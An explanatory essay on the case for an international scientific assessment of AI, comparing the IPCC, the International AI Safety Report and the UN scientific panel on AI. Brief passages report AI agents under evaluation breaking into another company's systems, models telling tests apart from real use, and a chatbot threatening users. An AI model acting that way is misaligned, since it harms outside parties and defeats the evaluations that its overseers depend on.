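# An international scientific assessment of generative AI: the case for one, who writes it, how it states uncertainty and how it reaches the United Nations

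## What a scientific assessment for governments is

In a scientific assessment, a group of experts reviews the existing research on a subject for the people who have to make decisions about it, and publishes its judgement of how much can be concluded from that research. Governments are preparing to negotiate over generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large bodies of data, and they have conflicting accounts of what it can do and how dangerous it is. An assessment is one way to narrow those differences before the talks.

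Governments are making big decisions about AI amid "often conflicting sources of evidence", in the words of a UN press release that ran in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal in 2027 among the G20, the group of large economies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases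 Human Responsibility for AI*, had argued in July that warnings of catastrophe work as free advertising for AI companies, and that a fixation on what the systems might do distracts from the question of who builds them to do it. A delegate will ask for limits on powerful systems or ask who answers for their design, depending on whether they believe Burnham or Salvaggio.

### Generative AI, general-purpose AI and AI agents

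"Generative AI" is the popular term, but most official assessments use "general-purpose AI" to mean AI that can do many kinds of task, or that developers can adapt to do them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an early attempt at a shared account, used this term, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept it in the latest edition of the series, now called the International AI Safety Report.

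The likely reason is that "generative" describes an output, and much of what worries governments is not an output in that sense. Bengio and colleagues count chatbots, image generators and video generators as general-purpose AI, but also systems that steer robots, and AI agents. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction. If an agent breaks into a computer network, it hardly matters that it did so by generating text. The wider term also covers AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, though few people outside the field would call it general-purpose. It is included because researchers can adapt models of that kind to several related problems.

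Even the definition of AI is disputed, and Salvaggio traces how its wording has changed. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) left out objectives and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this hides the people responsible. That seems too strong a verdict on the whole report, which also names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, in a line Salvaggio quotes with approval. But the complaint shows that an assessment can take a side, or appear to, in how it defines AI, before it presents any findings.

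### What an assessment does, and what it leaves to others

*What are scientific assessments?* (Kowarsch, 2014) quotes a standard definition of assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and to make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part and who issued the result. Being public distinguishes an assessment from the private advice that officials give a minister.

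Assessors gather research, weigh it and grade it. For example, the UN Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) compares two results on how AI affects jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A research paper would report one of these results, but assessors have to report both, judge how far each one applies, and tell the reader how much confidence the two together deserve. The UN Panel reads the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure concerns a narrow group of young workers, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

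An assessment is also larger than a research paper. A paper has one author or a few, often from a single discipline, and often takes less than a year. According to Kowarsch, a large assessment usually has more than 100 authors, covers nearly all the relevant literature, goes through several rounds of review that include policymakers, and often takes four to seven years. Its authors do no new experiments. They should also state plainly how certain each finding is, which the writer of an ordinary literature review can leave out.

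In a government white paper, by contrast, ministers set out what they intend to do and choose the evidence with that in view. A set of recommendations may come from independent experts, but it ends in advice. The UN has tried both advice and assessment on AI. The Secretary-General convened its High-Level Advisory Body in 2023 as a temporary group to give policy advice. It closed in 2024 after proposing, among other things, a scientific panel. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, which followed, will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to its *FAQ*.

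Scientific assessments for governments are usually described as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Kowarsch compares the experts to mapmakers and the policymakers to navigators. In practice, the experts describe what is likely to follow if a government takes a given action. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, explain that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. They also describe its benefits for research and for developers with little money. They leave governments to decide whether to restrict such models.

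It is hard to keep recommendations out of an assessment. In its chapter on the concentration of AI development, the UN Scientific Panel on AI observes that current systems reflect little of the world's linguistic diversity, then makes a mild recommendation: "Proactive investment is needed." In Kowarsch's view, every assessment involves value judgements, and the remedy is to set out the alternatives openly.

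### The short form

Delegates preparing for a negotiation seldom read a thousand pages. They can use an orientation document, a short assessment that sets out for governments what is established, what is disputed and what is unknown. "Orientation document" is a description, not an official title. Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017), in *Scientific assessments*, explain why sorting findings this way is useful. Once everyone can see which points are settled, they can turn to the rest, many of which prove to be disagreements about values that experts cannot resolve.

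The first report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the *Preliminary Report*, served this purpose. It came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva, and its web page describes it as "a common scientific starting point for discussion".

The thematic brief, which the UN Scientific Panel on AI can issue between its yearly reports, is shorter still. The panel announced the first one in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It left open whether today's safeguards will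 still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Why do governments use some assessments and ignore others? The usual answer comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, who found that expert information is more likely to affect decisions when it passes three tests at once. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists warn the public of eruptions. An earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, gives the definitions:

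- Credibility: the user believes that the information meets scientific standards.
- Relevance to decisions, which Cash and colleagues call salience: the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
- Legitimacy: the user regards the process as fair and as having taken account of the views and interests of those it affects.

All three are perceptions, so the same report can pass with one government and fail with another. Strength on two does not make up for failure on the third. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, and its technical quality was high, but governments largely ignored it. Experts disagree about which test it failed. Cash and colleagues say it lacked relevance, because it addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty had little interest in. Scholes and colleagues say it lacked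 legitimacy, because no body with the power to act had asked for it. Both explanations can be true, and a commission from governments might have fixed both problems.

Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet, as timing shows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate research, puts its drafts through long rounds of expert and government review. This makes them credible, but it means a cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If such a cycle had begun when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it would end in late 2028 at the earliest, by which time the technology would have changed greatly. The UN Panel chose speed and published its report under four months after first meeting on 3 March 2026. This made the report relevant to the Geneva meeting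 but left much less time for checking. The panel's thematic briefs take even less time, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Some changes improve an assessment in one respect without weakening it in another. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Adding such scientists can make the process fairer and also supply knowledge the original authors lacked and questions they had not thought to ask.

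### The bodies that recur

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit climate change. Governments approve the short opening section of each report, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line with the scientists present.

The ozone assessments are a little older. Scholes and colleagues trace the modern form to a 1985 assessment that prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three panels have served the treaty since the late 1980s. According to the National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, one covers the science of the ozone layer, one the environmental effects of its loss, and one the technologies and costs of replacing the chemicals.

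The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012 and does for living nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It grew out of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, whose organisers had failed to get formal intergovernmental status for that assessment. An IPBES assessment takes about three years.

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly to complement the UN's work.

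The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel covers the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Because Bengio leads both AI assessments, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

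### The working parts

It is tempting to think of an assessment as a report. Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer, in *Overview*, apply the word to the whole social process by which experts organise, evaluate and present what they know. Some of that process is out of the authors' hands, because, as the National Academies point out, the sponsor fixes the mandate and the institutional setting before work begins. The parts come in roughly this order:

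1. A sponsor, ideally one with the power to act on the answer, asks for the assessment and sets its terms.
2. The experts and the intended users agree on the questions. Scholes and colleagues recommend a "zero order draft", an annotated table of contents that both sides can argue over before anyone writes a chapter.
3. Somebody chooses the authors.
4. The authors decide what counts as evidence and when to stop collecting it. For the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, they stopped at research from before December 2025.
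5. They write the findings, keeping agreed points apart from disputed ones and marking the gaps.
6. They attach a statement of confidence to the findings, in words that should mean the same thing throughout.
7. Reviewers go through the drafts. In the procedure that Scholes and colleagues describe, two or three independent specialists read the first full draft of each topic, anyone interested may comment on the next, and the authors record how they answered.
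8. Somebody approves the text. For the IPCC's summaries this means governments. The UN Panel's members keep the decision to themselves, and its findings need no approval from the UN.
9. The result goes to the people who negotiate. The UN Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance, which next takes place in New York in May 2027.

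## The proposals, and the arguments for and against them

Proposals for an IPCC for AI are older than ChatGPT. In June 2018, shortly before a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, Canada and France announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They unveiled its mandate that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, called for "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", on subjects from privacy to the future of work, and gave the panel a mission to "support and guide the responsible adoption" of AI. These two jobs are hard to combine, because a body whose mission is to help countries adopt a technology will find it awkward to report that they should wait.

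The founders modelled their plan on the IPCC, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. A little over a year later the plan had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and the support of every G7 member except the United States. Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* reported that the White House called the body unnecessary bureaucracy that could hinder AI development. The White House changed its mind in May 2020, more for political reasons than scientific ones. In *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), its chief technology officer said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology". The partnership grew to 28 countries and the European Union, and the OECD later absorbed it. It did research on many AI issues, but when ChatGPT made the subject urgent, governments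 commissioned a new report instead of asking the partnership for one.

### Two plans from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) outlined four possible international bodies. One of them, the Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together under governments to assess the most advanced systems, including their uses for poor countries, their dangerous capabilities, who benefits from them and how regulation affects innovation. The main argument for it was that some dangers may call for international action before they appear, and governments can hardly prepare when experts have not agreed on how the technology might develop.

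Ho and colleagues were more doubtful about their own idea than most advocates are. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI offered nothing comparable. They suggested that the commission might have to help build the field it was meant to assess, by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also worried that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts could face political pressure without a mature discipline like climate science to shield them. They concluded that the goal was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission with broad political representation might fail to reach consensus, and that smaller and less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change. The commission was not created, but Bengio, one of the paper's eleven authors,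 was soon leading an effort close to the smaller, less formal alternative.

The proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety came three months later, timed for the Bletchley summit. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that politicians did not understand what they were about to regulate. The two wanted a panel to answer plain questions about which models exist, what they can do, what the risks are, and where the models might be in three years. No other proposal comes as close to asking for an orientation document, though Suleyman and Schmidt do not use that term.

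*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version. The panel would have no regulatory power, would cover only safety and security, and would help to create measures of AI progress where none existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing details. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author, so a company the panel would study helped to design it. That might have made companies more willing to share information, but it would also have given everyone else a reason to distrust the result. The proposal listed credibility and independent funding among the problems still to solve.

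The governments at Bletchley commissioned a more modest "state of the science" report, led by Bengio with a one-year mandate. It was to do the fact-finding proposed for the panel, but it was not a permanent institution and had no channel for receiving confidential company data.

### The Carnegie and Oxford division of labour

By the summer of 2024 that one-year mandate was running out, and the UN was negotiating its own panel. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School held a workshop in July on how the efforts should fit together. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew six ideas from it in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*.

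The first is that no single institution can do the whole job, because the requirements conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken it. Countries that mostly fear missing out on advanced AI will lose interest in a report that covers only its risks, but a report that covers everything becomes slow and unfocused. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but leaves out the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

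The second and third ideas divide the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on benefits as well as risks, over a cycle of several years. Governments would be deeply involved, much as they are in the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues thought this process would be valuable in addition to the report itself, because the officials who take part also work on AI policy at home and in other negotiations. A separate body would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would have editorial control, and governments might do little more than endorse the list of questions. The scientists could attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to fight over.

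Fourth, the second report needed a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates. One was the network of AI safety institutes, which includes Britain's. Another was the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations around the world.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
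| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are rough first judgements. They also considered the UN and advised against it, partly because producing a political report and a scientific one in the same institution could compromise the scientific one.

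The fifth proposal is to coordinate the two reports but keep them independent. The organisers could share some experts and hold joint events, and the UN could formally request the scientists' report as an input. But if the scientists had to wait for the UN, or felt pressure to match its findings, a separate report would serve no purpose. The last proposal is that Britain should continue its report until a replacement is ready.

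The advice had some success. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeated the two-report plan. Robert Trager, who worked on both the Ho and the Carnegie papers, later co-wrote a design for the UN body, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The UN Panel's broad report and the narrower International AI Safety Report now divide the subject roughly as the Carnegie paper recommended. But the safety report never got a permanent home, and the temporary arrangement has continued. Britain's AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition, together with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

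The UN's method, though, was close to the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues recommended. Its member states had agreed in September 2024 to create a panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*, and they settled on annual reports by independent experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel, but richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. As a result, both reports now come from independent scientists working quickly, and nobody produces the slower kind that governments and scientists write together.

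At the IPCC's pace, the UN would not have reported before 2030. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. The drawback of the UN's faster process is that no government has had to agree to the findings, so any government can disown them when negotiations start.

### A conference as the place for consensus

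In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argued that everyone had been working on the wrong problem. He separates evidence synthesis, which means collecting and organising what researchers have found, from consensus formation, which means getting experts to argue until they agree on more than they did before. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available and thinks it should stay a synthesis, but he argues that nobody was working on consensus formation. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, lead that work.

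He proposed three trials that would need few resources: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and conference debates with surveys of opinion before and after. He also named questions to start with, such as which tests count as "reflecting the state of the art". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools that meet this description, but experts have not agreed which tests qualify. A consensus would be useful to regulators almost at once, and would not require agreement about the future of humanity.

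The choice of NeurIPS is harder to defend. The conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and many industry researchers attend. Bommasani thinks it can manage the industry's influence much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews. But those rules stop people from judging their friends' papers, and they do not help much when the industry funds the conference itself. AI researchers are also the wrong people to settle questions about AI's effects on jobs or schools. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, want social scientists to assess the research on those effects.

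Bommasani wrote before the UN Panel existed, and said in a footnote that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might put its role in jeopardy. The panel went ahead, but it synthesises research, as the International AI Safety Report does, so it does not fill the gap Bommasani described.

### The argument for an assessment

These proposals differ over who should write the report and where. The reasoning underneath is much the same, and it goes roughly like this:

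1. Governments that accept the same facts find it easier to agree on what to do.
2. Most governments cannot assess the most advanced models themselves.
3. Companies hold much of the evidence, and have reasons to keep it private.
4. So a body that many governments trust should gather the evidence and judge it for all of them.

Proponents usually support the first premise with history. The IPCC's first report in 1990 gave governments a common understanding on which they based the climate treaty talks, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a paper on lessons for a panel on drug-resistant infections. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. Three cases can't show that it is necessary, especially since they are cases where assessments are known to have been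 useful. Bommasani points out that governments have often set important policy without consulting scientists.

A weaker version of the premise, that agreement on facts changes what people argue about, is easier to believe. Velasco and colleagues describe how this happened with genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, bodies such as the World Health Organization endorsed the view that approved crops were no riskier to health than ordinary ones. The dispute continued, but shifted from safety to ethics, economics and governance. Negotiators can work with this kind of dispute because they can trade one interest for another, which they cannot do with facts.

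The second premise is well supported. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted only seven jurisdictions, including the EU, with an AI safety institute or something like it. More were likely to follow, but most of the UN's 193 members were far from being able to test a frontier model. Even a government that can test models sees only part of what matters. The UN Secretary-General told the UN Panel's first meeting that "no country, no company, and no field of research" could see the full picture alone (Global Issues, *The world is looking to you for clarity*, 2026).

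Salvaggio warns that the UN Panel's account could become the only frame of reference for countries without their own research capacity. These countries cannot easily check the report, so they will accept its omissions along with its findings.

The third premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it first appears to. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. An international panel that only reads published research would not have found out either. An assessment needs some way to receive unpublished evidence. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it. Pouget and colleagues suggested intermediaries that would collect sensitive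 data, anonymize it and pass it on, perhaps backed by legal reporting duties. Without some way to get this evidence, company secrecy is more a reason for disclosure laws than for another report.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave the standard answer to the argument for waiting until the evidence is better. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which AI can advance suddenly, so governments will often have to decide before much research exists. Measures taken early on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be caught unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues adds that early measures can become entrenched, so a government may keep a bad rule long after its flaws are known.

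In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but the companies chose to act on thin evidence and accept the drawbacks, releasing the models with extra safeguards.

Time alone may not resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Bengio told UN News (2026) that capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. If he is right, governments that wait a year will have more evidence about last year's models but possibly less about the models in use by then.

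An assessment can help to a limited extent by keeping governments from treating a settled question as open, or an open one as settled. Governments and companies can also make decisions depend on evidence that does not exist yet. Either can commit in advance to a safeguard that takes effect when a model shows a certain capability, and governments can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Both approaches make the quality of the tests more important.

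### Can reports become an excuse for delay?

Casper and colleagues think that demanding evidence can itself do harm. They describe how industries in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change funded biased research, stressed the uncertainty and called for more study. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 the governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". We can't infer motives from this resemblance, as Casper and colleagues partly admit when they warn against reading too much into single quotations. Still, it is uncomfortable that Suleyman and Schmidt argued for a panel by warning against charging into "over-regulating".

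Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms, such as subtle social bias, are harder to measure than others. There is also no record of a harm that has not yet happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times without disaster before the flight that destroyed it. A government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will neglect harms that are undisclosed, hard to measure or unprecedented.

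They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. A duty to document risks or report incidents is far less burdensome than a ban, and it is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. This greatly eases the evidence dilemma, which is most severe for measures that are burdensome or hard to reverse. The proposal also answers much of the objection to assessments, because governments can require disclosure while commissioning a report, and the disclosures will improve the next report.

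Assessments have not always slowed government action. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the 1985 ozone assessment, and the climate convention two years after the IPCC's first report. The risk of delay is greater when a government can say it is waiting for the report, but annual publication means it can't use that excuse for long.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate negotiators can bargain over warming, which scientists can measure and which the Paris Agreement aims to keep well below 2°C. AI has no equivalent measure. The closest candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. But the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Experts can measure compute, but they have no agreed way to determine how much danger a given amount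 of compute poses.

Tests of what models can do have a similar problem. A model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked models' general capability.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Climate assessors work largely from peer-reviewed research and government data, while much of the best data on AI is private. Many governments also want an assessment of AI's benefits, whereas few want one of the benefits of warming, which makes it harder to agree even on what the report should be about.

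None of this rules out an assessment, because climate is only one precedent. Biodiversity can't be measured by a single number either, and IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity platform, still produces assessments that governments use. But Pouget and colleagues note that its flexible approach has made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, works well partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economics, so it is a less promising model than it looks. Biodiversity is probably the fairest comparison for AI, and it suggests more modest hopes. An AI assessment can show negotiators which dangers have good evidence behind them, but it is unlikely to give them a target.

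People also disagree about whether the IPCC is worth copying. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, says that the IPCC suffers from groupthink, that governments stack its author teams and that its reports are too pessimistic. It also warns that a similar panel for AI could end up approving models before they reach the market, a power the UN Panel does not have. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried instead that governments with an interest in low estimates push the IPCC to understate the danger, and they expected AI companies to push the same way.

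The second worry seems the more serious one for AI. Bommasani notes that groups seeking consensus tend to settle on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because those are easiest to agree on, and so may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that insisted on consensus would therefore tend to say little about the dangers that would be most serious if they were real.

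### Is the field too young?

Velasco, who heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, and colleagues say that scientists have no consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in which a field starts with many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. Much of AI research fits that description. Bommasani mentions experts who expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, and others who regard it as an important but normal technology.

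In 2023, Ho and colleagues were concerned about a shortage of research. That shortage has since eased, at least in volume: NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Certain kinds of data are still missing, such as data on what people use the models for.

Bommasani's reply to the objection is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and reached consensus only through long effort. That is encouraging, but unlike AI, the planet they were studying stayed roughly the same while they argued. His better reply is that people who disagree about the conclusion can still agree on what to measure. For example, experts differ over how dangerous it is to release a model openly, but they broadly agree that the question is about marginal risk, meaning how much danger the release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

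The contributors to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report offer some evidence for this. They include Casper, who objects to setting the bar for evidence too high, and Bommasani, whose earlier article on evidence-based policy Casper and colleagues criticise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, also contributed. Contributors do not have to endorse every sentence, so their participation falls well short of consensus, but it shows that people on different sides of the argument can help produce the same description of the evidence.

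### Too many reports, and too much rivalry

Duplicate studies are usually harmless and often useful, but Bommasani thinks that several groups each announcing a consensus will split the field. Governments could also pick whichever report suits them. Dividing subjects between the two reports reduces this danger, and Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their report. Both reports still cover loss of control, where a contradiction would do the most damage.

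On balance, two reports are better than one. If Salvaggio is right that some countries will depend entirely on what the UN Panel tells them, a second report gives them something to check it against. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change also strengthened the UN's own work. A bigger risk than having two reports on AI may be that they become entangled, which Pouget and colleagues warned against, since Bengio leads both.

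Rivalry between states is the hardest objection to answer. Governments can accept a fact and still refuse to act on it, or reject it because they dislike what it implies. An international assessment of agriculture, which more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008, criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. The stakes are higher with AI, because the leading countries see it as a source of military and economic power. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the United States is not.

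Advocates, including Pouget and colleagues, mostly concede that shared understanding does not guarantee cooperation. The United States stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI because of concerns about bureaucracy, then joined because of concerns about China, which shows how little the science may count. An assessment can still remove one excuse for inaction, because a government that accepts the evidence on a danger has to defend its refusal to act as a choice. A report can also keep experts from rival countries working on the same text while their governments are at odds. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, alongside a dozen or so American colleagues. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it.

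## Who writes the assessment

Authors are chosen differently for the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. In the IPCC, governments elect a committee, which picks the authors. For the safety report, the chair picks them. The UN Panel's members applied for the job, and the General Assembly appointed them from a list that the Secretary-General drew up.

### Three ways to choose authors

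At the start of each cycle, the IPCC's member governments elect a bureau of 34 scientists to lead the work. Once governments have agreed on a report's outline, they nominate experts to write it, as do the IPCC's observer organisations, which include UN agencies, scientific bodies and environmental groups. The bureau members responsible for that report then choose each chapter's authors. They look for expertise, a range of views and regions, a balance of men and women, and some people who have never written for the IPCC.

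Governments have plenty of influence under this system because they nominate many of the candidates and elect the people who choose among them. But no government can appoint an author by itself, and an observer organisation can nominate a scientist who is out of favour at home. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, has a similar system but reserves at least four fifths of the places for government nominees, so far fewer are open to scientists nominated by organisations.

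The safety report has simpler rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio, as chair, has the final say over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers. A secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on who should join, but he can overrule it. The UK government said these rules were inspired by the IPCC and similar bodies, but nobody in the IPCC has nearly this much power.

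Governments take part through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN can each nominate one person to comment on drafts, and the chair decides any point the advisers cannot settle. The July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that governments understood the job in different ways. Brazil, China and India nominated professors, Britain the chief scientific adviser of its technology ministry, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. The United States was absent from the panel by the 2026 edition.

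A single chair can assemble a team quickly, and a famous one can persuade good people to join. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. But a government that distrusts Bengio has little reason to trust a team he chose.

The UN recruited for its own panel through an open call. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asked the Secretary-General to hold the call and recommend 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. He had to weigh expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, a weak requirement because he could still choose other people.

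Candidates had from 25 September to 31 October 2025 to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay for the three-year term and required applications in English, even though the panel was meant to include every region. Still, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's own digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted eight days later.

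### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the people on the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one. The United States had not done so six months earlier, when the Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus.

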